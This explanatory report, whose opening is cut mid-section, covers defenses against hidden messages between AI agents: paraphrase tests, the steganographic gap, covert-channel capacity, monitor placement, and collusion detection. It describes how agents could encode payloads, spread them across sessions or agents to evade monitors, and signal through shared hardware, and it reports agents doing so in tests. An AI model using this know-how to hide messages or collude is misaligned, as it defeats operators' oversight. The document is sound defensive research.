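Here $t$ is how often a student shows the trait after training on the rewritten data, the original data, or data from a neutral teacher (the control). If rewriting lowered the rate in the owl experiment from 60% to 24%, with the control at 12%, a quarter of the transfer would remain.

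The control has to be a student trained on a neutral teacher's output, because training alone can shift preferences. In one of Yanagisawa and colleagues' models, training on solutions from a neutral teacher lowered the probability of naming dogs from 20% to 11%. Training on solutions from a teacher with a preference for dogs lowered it to 2%, so a student's preference can even move away from its teacher's.

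Transfer also depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of a small add-on, though Tang and colleagues observed it in a small Pythia model trained in full. The test prompt can matter just as much. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student under a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 98% of its answers with that prompt, but in only 13% without any system prompt. An operator who tested it only without the prompt could easily conclude that a defense had worked.

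## Paraphrasing as a test for hidden information

An operator can also use a paraphraser to look for hidden information. If a reader does worse on a task with a faithful paraphrase than with the original text, the original wording may have carried information the reader used. In most experiments so far, researchers planted a payload and checked whether it arrived. An operator examining ordinary output doesn't know whether it contains a payload, so the test measures the reader's performance instead.

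Researchers developed this test for chains of thought, but it applies equally to messages between two agents.

### Training on paraphrased reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues had a second model paraphrase the beginning of a model's reasoning, then let the original model continue from the paraphrase and answer. Its accuracy hardly changed on almost all tasks, so the benefit of reasoning probably didn't depend on the exact phrasing.

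Later models learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers and might also teach them to use wording as a code. Fabien Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, tested this on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

1. Roger collected 10,000 pieces of the model's reasoning that led to correct answers in math.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased them in a standardized style, with some random variation.
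3. Roger trained one copy of the base model, the version from before reinforcement learning, on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases.
4. Both copies then wrote their own reasoning and answers for problems from MATH, a standard test.

The copies did about equally well. If the original model had depended on a code in its wording, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse. As a check, Roger trained other copies to answer without reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 first. Both groups did poorly, so the content of the reasoning mattered and extra room for computation wasn't enough.

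Roger also estimated how much encoded reasoning could have contributed. If the paraphraser broke at least a fifth of any link between wording and answers, encoded reasoning accounted for at most five times the difference between the two copies, or about 7 percentage points. Reasoning as a whole contributed more than 50 points. Roger called this a rough argument and said a difference of 5 points in a future model would be very concerning.

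Paraphrasing each paragraph as the model writes it would be a more direct test, but it can hurt the performance of a model that hides nothing. Roger found that asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%, even without any paraphrasing.

In February 2026, Anthropic included a test for encoded content in the system card (safety report) released with Claude Opus 4.6. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz et al., 2026) says that the test followed Roger's method and that no other leading AI company had publicly reported trying to rule out encoded reasoning.

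### Six codes and two paraphrasers

Roger's method works only if the paraphraser removes the code and keeps everything else. Anwar and colleagues tested this with codes they had planted. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to summarize loan applications and, separately, to accept or reject an application from its summary alone. In this artificial data, the right decision depended entirely on the applicant's nationality, which the summary wasn't allowed to mention. The financial facts alone predicted the decision about 70% of the time.

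For each of six codes, they trained the model to signal the nationality in the summary and to use the signal when deciding. Before paraphrasing, the model made the right decision every time. They then tried two sets of paraphrasing instructions, a mild set adapted from Roger's and an aggressive set that told the paraphraser to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure but preserve the meaning. The table shows how often the model still decided correctly.

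| What carried the signal | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | 100% | 61% |
| Style of list | 96% | 74% |
| Choice between two synonyms | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Which risks the summary discussed | 100% | 95% |
| Favorable or unfavorable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphrase left the code in the headings intact, so a tester who saw no drop after it might wrongly conclude that the headings carried no code. The last two codes were part of the text's meaning, so they survived even the aggressive paraphrase, as the semantic-entropy bound implies.

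These results also weaken Roger's estimate. The mild paraphraser removed less than a fifth of the advantage from codes in headings and lists, so the assumption behind the 7-point limit would not have held for them. The comparison is loose, because Anwar and colleagues used a different paraphrasing model and text that can vary more than a math solution. They also point out that codes a model develops by itself may be less clear-cut and easier to disrupt than planted ones.

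Training adds two more ways to miss a code. If a paraphraser consistently swaps numbered and bulleted lists, the new copy could learn the code in reverse, just as a receiver can undo a rewriter that swaps every synonym. There may also be too few examples for either copy to learn the code, in which case both would do equally well even though the original model used it.

### When a drop is a false alarm

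The aggressive paraphraser disrupted more codes but also changed more facts. A model compared 600 summaries with their paraphrases and flagged 16% of the paraphrases for losing or altering relevant content, versus about 3% for the mild paraphraser. One paraphrase changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses, and another changed 12 years to "a decade and a half".

To measure the effect of such errors, Anwar and colleagues paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no code. The overall accuracy of a model trained on ordinary summaries fell from 69% to 66%. Its accuracy on applications it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59%, while its accuracy on those it should have accepted rose from 71% to 74%. The paraphrases had often replaced exact figures with vaguer language, which hid warning signs such as high expenses. A tester who looked only at applications that should have been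 rejected could mistake this loss of facts for the removal of a code.

Even the paraphrases in Roger's experiment weren't always faithful. In one example, the original model correctly calculated −2 and decided to check its work, but the paraphrase called the result wrong before the check. The copy trained on the paraphrases still performed well on MATH, though such changes might have lowered performance in a harder subject.

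An unfamiliar style can also lower performance. A base model may have more trouble learning from paraphrases that don't resemble its original training text, so Roger asked for common formatting. Damage to a text can lower performance too, even when no code is involved. In another of Roger's experiments, randomly deleting 20% of the words made a trained copy much less accurate, but the loss was about the same for the original reasoning and the paraphrases.

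A drop in performance is therefore a reason to investigate further. A tester can compare the facts in the original and the paraphrase, try a second paraphraser, and apply the same paraphraser to text known to contain no hidden code. If performance falls just as far on that text, the paraphraser is the likely cause.

### When the reasoning isn't in the text

A paraphrase test can also show no drop in performance because the model does its important reasoning internally. Rewriting the visible text then makes no difference, but the operator still can't see how the model reached its answer.

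*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better, when asked, at controlling what their written reasoning shows. Roger's checks with no reasoning and with counting made it unlikely that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the math problems without useful written reasoning. A newer model that solves the same problems without writing anything down would need a harder test.

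Researchers can look for such reasoning inside the model. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a method from Anthropic that translates a model's internal activity into plain English. One part writes a description of the activity, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Audits using the method found that models often think far more than their written reasoning shows. A paraphrase test can't reveal that difference because it changes only the text.

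### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues proposed measuring what readers can do with the original text, instead of trying to remove a code. Their *steganographic gap* compares a receiver with a trusted monitor, a model of similar ability that doesn't know any code the sender might use. Both attempt the same task with and without the text. The gap is the difference in how much the text helps them:

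$$\Delta = (R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}}) - (M_{\text{with}} - M_{\text{without}})$$

Here $R$ and $M$ are the best scores the receiver and the monitor can achieve. Subtracting the score each gets without the text accounts for what each already knows.

Suppose an operator suspects that an agent is using the backup report to tell another agent which of two servers to shut down. Without the report, the receiver and the monitor each name the right server 50% of the time. With it, the receiver is right 95% of the time and the monitor 60%. The report raises the receiver's accuracy by 45 percentage points and the monitor's by 10, so the gap is 35 points.

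Anwar and colleagues also use a normalized version:

$$\tilde{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{with}} - M_{\text{without}}}{R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}}}$$

In the example, this is 1 − 10/45, or about 0.78, so the monitor can't use 78% of the help the receiver gets from the report.

The gap measures how useful hidden information is for the task, whereas capacity measures how many bits of it a message can carry. The choice of server is a single bit, but it can produce a large gap because the task depends on it. A long hidden text irrelevant to the task produces no gap. The gap therefore suits an operator worried about a particular kind of harm. Measuring it also doesn't require a sample of normal messages for comparison, so it can reveal a code that leaves no statistical trace.

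In the loan experiment, the monitor was a model trained on 1,500 ordinary summaries. The receiver did better than the monitor by 27 to 52 points on every code, including the two codes carried by the summaries' meaning, which the paraphrase test missed. After the aggressive paraphrase, the gaps for those two codes were still 42 and 30 points.

The aggressive paraphrase made the gap negative for the two codes based on wording (−32 and −21 points). The receiver had learned to rely on the code, so without the code it did worse than the monitor, which still used the financial facts. The gap fell to 13 points for headings and 8 points for lists.

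### Two ways to close the gap

A paraphraser can reduce the gap by making the text clearer to the monitor or less useful to the receiver. The table shows both outcomes for the suspicious backup report.

| Version of the report | Receiver's accuracy | Monitor's accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Paraphrase that reveals the code | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Paraphrase that destroys the code | 60% | 60% | 0 |

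A paraphrase can close the gap by revealing the code or by destroying it, but only revealing it helps the operator oversee the agents. Destroying the code blocks this message without showing what the sender was trying to arrange, and the sender may try another way. When a model is reading its own reasoning, destroying the code can also remove work the model needs to answer correctly.

When paraphrasing reveals the code, the receiver still gets the payload, now in plain language. To prevent the shutdown, an operator has to read the paraphrase and stop the message before delivery.

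Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to reveal codes using CoinFlip, a simple task in which a model reads which flips changed a coin's state and works out whether it ends on heads or tails. They had trained one model to use two codewords each for heads and tails in its reasoning. Reading this reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 points. It helped a monitor trained without codewords by only about 4 points, so the normalized gap was 0.92. The gap was 0.29 for a monitor that had learned two of the four codewords.

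Anwar and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as the paraphraser. They rewarded it for reducing the gap and penalized it when the receiver's answer changed, so destroying the information was a poor strategy. The trained paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap by making the reasoning much more useful to the monitor while preserving its value to the receiver. A second paraphraser, trained only to support correct answers and keep the receiver's answer the same, did not have this effect.

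This result comes from one small code. The training required questions with known answers and a receiver that could read the code, and an operator facing an unknown code may have neither. The method also conflicts with Roger and Greenblatt's advice to use a paraphraser too weak to read hidden information. This paraphraser was rewarded for making that information readable, so the operator has to trust what it writes.

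An operator can also leave the text unchanged and have the monitor reason for longer. When Anwar and colleagues did this with CoinFlip texts, the gap shrank, and the monitors more often worked out what the codewords meant.

Another option is to train the sender to write more clearly. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model for reasoning that is informative about its output, measured by the mutual information between the two. The training uses no monitor, so the model can't learn to fool one. Monitoring improved in three models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons; one of these models had been trained against a monitor. A private code could in principle also be informative about a model's output, so an operator would still need to check that someone other than the model can read the reasoning.

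### When the gap is misleading

The measured gap can be too large if the tester underestimates the monitor. On the loan summaries with a code in their headings, the monitor was right 48% of the time. These summaries were longer and more analytical than those it had trained on, and it tended to accept every application. Asking it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding raised its accuracy to 65% and reduced the gap from 52 points to about 35.

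Instructions can make an even larger difference. Tailor and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 72 texts with hidden messages. It recovered five of the messages at first, and 57 after it was told how to extract the hidden symbols. The same kind of help raised GPT-5.4-mini's total only from 16 to 30. A monitor's failure to recover a message therefore doesn't prove that it can't, and a tester should try several prompts and several monitors.

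A gap that persists across capable monitors is stronger evidence of a code, but it doesn't prove that the sender meant to hide anything. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 was somewhat denser than that of earlier models and contained more jargon. A less capable monitor could produce a gap on such text just because the text is hard to follow.

The results also depend on which model is used as the monitor. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, monitors based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than monitors based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that related models may share tendencies that help them read each other's text, or that the newer models' safety training interfered. A model closely related to the sender may therefore be better at reading its text but less trustworthy as a monitor.

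A small gap can be misleading too, because its size depends on the task used to measure it. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in math solutions but left the digits readable. The gap was close to zero when the task was to find the answer, but much larger when the task was to tell whether the text mentioned being tested, because the monitor needed the words for that. An operator who checks only whether the agents' work is correct could miss a hidden plan unrelated to that work.

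The gap also misses information that the receiver doesn't use during the test. The receiver might save a signal and act on it a week later. It might also recognize the test and deliberately do badly, which would make the text look useless. Anwar and colleagues argue that deliberately doing badly is hard, since ignoring the text entirely would look suspicious. The receiver would have to match the monitor's performance without necessarily knowing which monitor the operator was using.

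### Editing the hidden message

A tester who knows the code can change the hidden message separately from the visible one. Tailor and colleagues did this with texts from which Gemini 3.5 Flash had already recovered the hidden message. They accepted an edit only if a model rated it at least 7 out of 10 for preserving the visible meaning.

When 60 texts were reworded but kept their hidden message, Gemini still returned that message 59 times, so rewording alone rarely prevented decoding. In another 49 texts, the hidden message was completely replaced, and Gemini returned the new one 48 times. This is much better evidence that Gemini was using the code than a drop in accuracy after an ordinary paraphrase, which changes style, wording and sometimes facts together.

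This method requires a known code, because a tester who doesn't know where a message is hidden can't tell which edits preserve it. Even Tailor and colleagues, who had chosen the codes, at first overlooked some of the ways models applied them. Under one rule, Gemini recovered 331 of 400 hidden messages from its own texts, but the original checking program found none of the expected encodings. The researchers had to examine the texts and extend the program before it could reconstruct many of the messages.

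These edits are therefore most useful for checking the other tests. A tester can plant a known code, confirm by editing it that the receiver relies on it, and then see whether the paraphrase test or the steganographic gap detects it. If a test misses the planted code, a negative result from that test on ordinary messages is little evidence that they contain no hidden code, at least of that kind.

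In *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (December 2026), Shiromani and colleagues look for a model's ability to hide its reasoning. They use transfer learning, in which training on one task affects performance on another. A reliable test of this kind would help an operator decide, before models exchange any messages, which ones need closer monitoring. It would not show whether a particular message contains a payload, because a model that can hide information may not be doing so.

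## The cases compared: residual capacity and the monitoring of multi-agent systems

The defenses covered so far act on different layers of a message, and researchers tested them in different ways. The table gives the main result for each.

| Layer | Operation | What it removed | What remained | Cost | Could the sender adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Unicode rules with an allow-list | Every character not on the list | Visible choices, such as spelling and optional commas | Almost none in plain English, serious in some languages | Only by using permitted characters |
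| Wording | Context-aware paraphrase (2023) | Most of the payload, in schemes of up to 30 bits | Up to about 3 bits per kilobyte | 8% lower scores on open-ended questions, 50% more time | No |
| Wording | Rewriting every response | 103 of 104 synonym payloads | 1 synonym payload | Every clean response changed | No |
| Wording | Rewriting flagged responses | 72 of 104 synonym payloads with a sensitive detector, 1 with a cautious one | 32 or 103 synonym payloads | 35 or 1 of 104 clean responses changed | Only among prepared versions |
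| Wording (watermarks) | One paraphrase | Nearly all of a 32-bit payload in token choices | Sentence-level marks, recognized in 88% of book summaries | One more model call per text | No, but the designers expected rewriting |
| Meaning | Ideal paraphrase (theory) | All choices of wording | All choices of meaning | None, by assumption | Yes, up to the logarithm of the number of options |
| Meaning | Fixed formats | Everything outside the fields | At most 9 bits in a record with 512 versions | Up to 4 points of task coverage in travel planning | Yes, and the ceiling still holds |
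| Training data | Rewording by another model | Part of a preference, which fell from 58% to 36% | The rest of the preference | One more model call per example | No sender chooses a payload |

### Which figures are comparable

Converting these results into a common unit can mislead. Synonym payloads held about 2 bits per response, and one in 104 survived when the defense rewrote everything. That is about 0.02 bits per response, a hundredth of the 2 bits per answer that got past the 2023 paraphraser. But the 2023 senders tried to hide up to 30 bits, and even a defense that let every 2-bit synonym payload through would have leaked no more than the 2023 paraphraser did.

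A detection rate depends on text length and on how many false alarms the tester accepts, and trait strength has no fixed relation to bits per message.

Comparisons within one test are safer than comparisons across tests. The two rows on rewriting responses use the same texts and rewriter, so the difference between them comes from the detector. An operator choosing between two rewriters therefore has to test both on the same traffic, with the same senders trying to get covert messages past them.

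The rows on meaning contain ceilings instead of measurements. The ceiling for an ideal paraphrase assumes a paraphraser that nobody has built, but an operator can use a fixed format today and calculate its ceiling in advance.

### What a small residue adds up to

At 3 bits per kilobyte, sending a 128-bit encryption key takes about 43 kilobytes of messages. A megabyte carries about 3,000 bits, enough for several sentences of instructions. These totals assume that the receiver can store the bits it receives and that the sender can correct errors.

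The second assumption is realistic. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a paper on computers that handle classified data, notes that reliable signaling through a noisy covert channel requires error-control coding. Such coding works even when each bit is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

After randomized rewriting in the StegoGuard-LM test, 54% of the token-rank bits that the receiver returned were correct. The excess over guessing may be chance, but if it were real, the capacity per returned bit would be

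$$C = 1 - H(0.46) \approx 0.005 \text{ bits}$$

where $H(0.46)$ is the entropy of a choice with probabilities 0.46 and 0.54. The receiver would need about 28,000 such bits for a 128-bit key. It returned about six per rewritten text, so the key would take some 4,400 texts. That is slow for one pair of agents, but a large system might exchange as many messages in a day.

Plain repetition is less efficient than the best codes. A sender using majority vote would have to send one bit about 840 times to deliver it with 99% reliability. That many repetitions could still be worthwhile if the bit is a signal to start a plan both agents already know.

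Weak leaks are also hard to rule out. A tester who wants an 80% chance of distinguishing 54% accuracy from guessing, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about 1,200 independent bits. For 51% accuracy, the tester needs nearly 20,000. A test on a hundred short messages can show that a rewriter stops large payloads, but it provides little evidence about slow leaks.

### The bandwidth thresholds of 1985

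Computer security engineers have long had to decide how much leakage to tolerate. The US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1985 has a chapter on the subject, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. It sets three thresholds for computers that hold information at several levels of secrecy:

- **Above 100 bits per second**, a channel's bandwidth is "high". Many computer terminals ran at about this speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device could display it.
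- **Below 1 bit per second**, a channel is acceptable in most settings.
- **Above 1 bit in ten seconds**, the system should be able to audit the channel's use wherever possible.

The reasoning behind the thresholds still applies. Some slow channels are so deeply built into a system that removing them would reduce performance too much. Auditing doesn't slow the system, so administrators can at least detect a serious leak and respond to it.

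The table applies these thresholds to agents whose rewritten messages carry 3 bits per kilobyte. The third row assumes about four bytes per token.

| Traffic | Hidden bits per second | Time to pass a 128-bit key | Position in the 1985 guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 1 KB per minute | 0.05 | 43 minutes | Below the audit threshold |
| One agent, 1 KB every ten seconds | 0.3 | 7 minutes | Acceptable, with auditing |
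| One agent writing 100 tokens per second without a break | 1.2 | Under 2 minutes | Just above the acceptable rate |
| 100 agents, 1 KB per minute each | 5 | 26 seconds | Above the acceptable rate |
| 2,000 agents, 1 KB per minute each | 100 | About 1 second | At the threshold for "high" |

The last two rows are for agents that divide the payload among themselves and send the pieces to a common receiver. With Shportko's 14 bits per kilobyte, every rate would be almost five times as high.

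Residual capacity that looks negligible for one agent may be too large for a population of agents. But a rate limit is poorly suited to protecting very small secrets. A channel of 1 bit per second, acceptable under the guideline, can pass a 128-bit key in about two minutes and nearly 11 kilobytes in a day. For a key, the total number of bits leaked matters more than the speed, and no practical rate limit is low enough to stop a one-bit signal.

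### Where to put the rewriting stage

The rewriting stage has to act after the sender's last chance to influence the text and before the receiver or any of its tools can read it. Dimgba and Williams consider one deployment in which an attacker has compromised the software that turns a model's predictions into text, and another in which the attacker intercepts the finished output and alters it using a copy of the model. A rewriter built into the same software as the model could fail in the first case, and in the second it would run before the attacker alters the text.

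A separate service on the only route between the agents avoids both problems. The operator should block direct connections so that an agent can't bypass the service by writing to another agent's inbox. The service applies the character rules, then the format check or the paraphraser, then the character rules again.

The operator should run the paraphrasing service, using a model that neither agent can instruct or retrain. A weak model from a different family is the most cautious choice, because it is less likely to recognize a code or pass on its own traits. The paraphraser only has to read a message and return another one, so it doesn't need code tools, internet access or a memory of earlier messages.

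When two organizations exchange messages, each may want its own paraphraser, the sender to stop its agents from leaking secrets and the receiver to protect its agents from hidden signals. Neither then has to trust the other's model, but the message passes through two paraphrasers and picks up the errors of both. For routine transactions, a fixed format agreed in advance would introduce fewer errors.

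The operator also has to decide which version of a message to keep in the sender's history. Keeping the delivered version gives both agents the same history and lets the sender correct mistakes, such as a retry moved from noon to one o'clock. It also shows the sender which word choices survive. For most work, the delivered version is probably better, since a cooperating receiver could tell the sender what arrived anyway.

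### Why the monitor needs both versions

The monitor should see the original message as well as the rewrite, because a paraphraser that destroys a code also destroys the evidence of it. Invisible characters are the clearest example. The character rules remove them easily, but an agent that sends hundreds of them should be investigated.

Keeping both the original and the rewritten message also helps the operator diagnose ordinary errors. If a receiver retries the wrong files, the operator can check whether the sender named the wrong ones or the paraphraser changed them. When researchers discover a new kind of code, the operator can search old originals for it. Each log entry should include the time of delivery, the version of the rewriter and any random seed, so that someone can repeat the rewrite exactly.

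The archive of originals must be kept out of the agents' reach, since an agent that can search it can read everything its partners wrote, unfiltered. The originals must also be kept out of training data, because they may carry traits of the models that wrote them.

A monitor that reads the original messages is a possible receiver. If it is a copy of the sender, it might recognize a hidden message and act on it. The operator can limit the damage by using a different model as the monitor and letting it send agents only a few fixed values, such as "deliver", "hold" and "reject". Detailed reports can go to people. Even these three values carry up to 1.6 bits per message, so the agents should learn only whether a message arrived.

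### Limiting traffic and shared history

An operator can set a budget for the total hidden information that might pass between two agents. A rough estimate is

$$B = n\,(Lr + m)$$

where $n$ is the number of messages, $L$ their average length in kilobytes, $r$ the residual capacity of the wording in bits per kilobyte, and $m$ the number of bits the sender can encode in choices of meaning. For 200 messages of half a kilobyte, with $r$ at 3 and $m$ at 3, the total is 200 × (1.5 + 3), or 900 bits. Two thirds of it comes from meaning. Shortening the messages by half would save 150 bits, while having the operator's scheduler pick the hour of the retry would save 600.

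The estimate is only as accurate as $r$, which comes from tests with particular senders. With fixed 9-bit records, the total for 200 messages would be higher, at 1,800 bits, but that maximum holds however capable the sender is.

Operators can also regularly replace secrets that can change. If the operator issues a new 128-bit key after every 10 kilobytes of traffic, about 30 bits of each key could leak at the 2023 rate, and the remaining 98 would still be far too many to guess. Keeping the key away from the agents and having ordinary software use it for them is better still.

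Shared history gives a receiver somewhere to collect fragments of a payload and gives both sides time to develop a code. The operator can limit this by clearing the agents' memories between tasks or changing which agents work together. Agents that forget a project have to read about it again, and notes and files that survive the reset can restore whatever they forgot. Clearing memory also has limited effect on copies of the same model, which may share enough to settle on a code without any history.

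### Text that must not change

Some parts of a message have to arrive exactly as written. Exempting them from rewriting is risky if the sender decides what qualifies, because the sender could label a whole message as code. The warden needs its own check for each kind of text.

A quotation is the easiest to check. The sender names the document and the passage, and the warden copies the words from the document. The sender then controls only which passage is quoted, a choice that can carry about 10 bits if 1,000 passages would serve equally well. The same approach works for file names, account numbers and other values in a database.

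For program code, software that parses the programming language can do more than a paraphraser. A formatter removes choices of spacing, and a refactoring tool can rename a variable everywhere at once without breaking the program. The warden can also delete comments or send them through the paraphraser separately. Running the program's tests afterwards catches many mistakes, but tests rarely cover everything a program does. None of these steps removes choices such as which algorithm to use.

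Random-looking values need another solution because they can't be paraphrased. For example, a sender could replace a 256-bit checksum (a short number calculated from a file to detect changes) with a payload of the same length. To prevent this, the warden can itself calculate the checksum from the file. It can also generate keys and random identifiers instead of accepting them from an agent.

Digitally signed text is the hardest case, because a signature is a mathematical proof of who wrote a text, and changing one character of the text invalidates the signature. Inside one organization, the warden can verify the sender's signature, rewrite the message and sign the new version with its own key. The receiver then trusts the warden instead of the sender, so the warden can forge messages. Neither side would have accepted this in Simmons's arms-control problem, but an operator that controls all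 the agents already has that power.

If an outside party needs the original signature, as with a contract, the text cannot be rewritten. The operator can send such documents on a separate route, keep them few and have a person or a trusted model approve each one. Templates further reduce the sender's freedom, because the sender fills in a few values and the rest is fixed. Some signature methods give the sender another choice by allowing many valid signatures for one text, so the warden should require a method that allows only one, or produce the signature itself.

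### Measured costs in current agent systems

Dimgba and Williams measured how much the defense lengthened responses, but not the delay it added or the computing it required. In a group of 48 clean responses, deterministic rewriting made the text 7.3% longer on average, which gives the next agent more to read. The defense rewrote only 16 of the 48, so those must have grown by about 22%.

Defenses against other attacks on agents give an idea of the overhead of running a defense. *ExpGuard* (2026) compares ways to protect the stored experience that agents learn from. The table shows the average overhead they add per task.

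| Defense | Extra time | Extra model tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.7 seconds | 0 |
| OWASP AMG | 1.7 seconds | 0 |
| ExpGuard, which repairs selected entries | 9.7 seconds | 1,598 |
| A language model that audits and rewrites | 24.3 seconds | 4,067 |

The rewriting defense is the closest to a paraphraser and also the slowest. Repairing only selected entries cut the time by 60%, but that saving depends on selecting the right ones, which was the weak point in the StegoGuard-LM test.

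Other measurements of overhead vary widely. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), four defenses of agents' memory each increased token use on harmless traffic by 0% to 3%, and by 4.5% when combined. None had a detectable effect on accuracy, though the test could have missed a change of a few percentage points. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that SmoothLLM, which processes each request in several rounds, could increase delay and energy use by more than 400%. A paraphraser that writes one new version should be much closer to the low end of this range than a method that makes many small edits to remove a watermark completely.

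*The Price of Safety* also found that most of the performance loss previously reported for one defense came from a change of model rather than the defense itself. A fair test of a rewriting stage therefore uses the same agents and models with the stage on and off. It also measures more than accuracy, because a defense can withhold information without changing the answers in that test.

*AttriGuard* (2026) gives figures that can be used to estimate roughly how many tokens paraphrasing would add. Undefended agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash read about 11,900 tokens and wrote about 800 per task. A paraphraser that read and rewrote all their output would add about 1,600 tokens, or 13%. For agents based on Llama 3.3 70B, which read more and wrote less, it would add 4%. The estimate leaves out the paraphraser's own instructions, and providers usually charge more for output tokens than for input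 tokens, so the cost could rise by a larger percentage.

Delay is harder to avoid, because the receiver has to wait. The undefended agents took 11 to 14 seconds per task, and AttriGuard's defense against prompt injection roughly tripled that. If a paraphraser takes two seconds per message, a task with 50 messages in sequence takes 100 seconds longer. Agents that work in parallel would lose less time. When the sender's software fills in a fixed format directly, the message needs only a quick check.

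Monitoring also requires computing power, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts at roughly 20% of that used by the monitored models. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which also examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system finds a concern. That may be fast enough to stop a long operation, but the receiver will already have read the message. Rewriting delays messages because it has to happen before delivery, but an operator can't avoid that delay by relying on this kind of monitoring instead.

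### Channels outside the text

Rewriting messages does nothing about the other ways agents can affect each other. *A Guideline on Covert Channels* divides covert channels into two types, and agents have many opportunities to use both. In a *storage channel*, one process writes something that another can read. In a *timing channel*, one process changes how it uses the computer, and another detects the difference in response time.

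Even when the warden delivers messages on a fixed schedule, the sender can still signal by choosing whether to write. Sending a standard message in every empty slot would hide that choice too, but it would add useless traffic.

Agents that work on the same project usually share a folder. File names, sizes and dates can all carry information, and a single image can hold far more hidden data than the surrounding text. If agents can exchange a one-megabyte file without inspection, limiting the hidden capacity of their messages to 3 bits per kilobyte achieves very little. The operator can give each agent a private workspace and move files between workspaces through the same service that handles messages.

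Tool calls can carry hidden information because an agent that searches a database or books a room leaves traces that others may see. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, points out that how much a tool's inputs can carry depends on its design. Tools that accept only structured values, remove extra spaces and put inputs into a standard form leave less room for hidden information than tools that accept free text. As with messages, an agent can still send information through its choice of which call to make.

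**Shared hardware and services.** Programs on one computer compete for its processor and memory, even when they can't read each other's files. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that agents testing the company's defenses had communicated between isolated tasks through shared hardware. Running agents on separate machines closes that route but leaves more computers partly idle. Shared software can also be a problem. By August, OpenAI had reconfigured its research systems to remove shared services that might be vulnerable.

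It makes sense to deal with the highest-capacity channels first. An operator can list everything that one agent can change and another can observe, then estimate the capacity of each item. If two agents run on separate machines and share no files or tools, their messages may be the main risk. Separating agents that share a computer and a folder is a higher priority than paraphrasing their messages.

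### Statistical monitoring across organizations

A company can rewrite its own agents' messages, but not the messages sent inside another company. On a marketplace where agents from competing suppliers submit bids, for example, a few agents could secretly agree on who wins each round. They may need only one to three bits per round, and each bid can look reasonable. The marketplace could require a fixed format for bids, but it can't change the prices in them.

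Ghanem proposes a detector for such cases that needs no access to the models. It looks for statistical patterns in messages, tool calls and timing, including links between what agents write and which agents later win. One of its tests shuffles the agents' identities many times. If the real identities predict the outcomes much better than the shuffled ones, the agents may be coordinating. But in a real market the cheapest supplier also wins more often than chance, so the comparison has to account for legitimate differences between agents, such as price.

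The detector works on logs, so it doesn't delay messages. Its threshold is calibrated on episodes without collusion so that only 1% or 0.1% of them would trigger an alarm. These episodes have to resemble current traffic, which is hard to ensure when agents and markets change.

How well the detector works is still unknown. The result tables in the August 2026 paper contain "illustrative placeholders", not measurements. The paper's firm result is a limit that applies to any detector with the same view of the traffic:

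$$\text{detection rate} \le \alpha + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $\varepsilon$ is the relative entropy between ordinary and colluding traffic, which measures how much they differ statistically. If $\alpha$ is 1% and $\varepsilon$ is 0.005, no detector can catch more than 6% of cases of collusion.

Small differences accumulate if the monitor can connect the messages, because the $\varepsilon$ values of independent messages add up. Ten messages with 0.005 each raise the limit to about 17%, and a hundred raise it to 51%. An actual detector may do worse, but these limits show why Ghanem considers spreading payloads across several sessions an important way to escape detection. A monitor that starts afresh with every session never gets past the low limit. To connect sessions, a monitor needs stable identifiers for the agents and records that go back further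 than the agents' own memories.

The monitor often sees only part of the traffic. Ghanem calculates that seeing a quarter of the messages reduces $\varepsilon$ to at most a quarter of its value, and regards this as a cautious estimate when messages are related. But if agents routinely send identical copies of a report to four partners, one copy reveals as much about the report as all four, so an organization with a partial view may be able to detect more than the formula suggests.

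Rewriting and statistical monitoring can support each other. A sender that has to repeat its payload to get past a paraphraser probably leaves a stronger pattern in the original messages, which a detector can use if the organizations involved keep the messages and agree to share them or their statistics. Ghanem recommends combining the detector with rate limits, deliberate disruption of the agents' timing, and audit logs. If a sender imitates ordinary traffic exactly, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the detector doesn't help, but a rewriter can still remove a payload from the wording.
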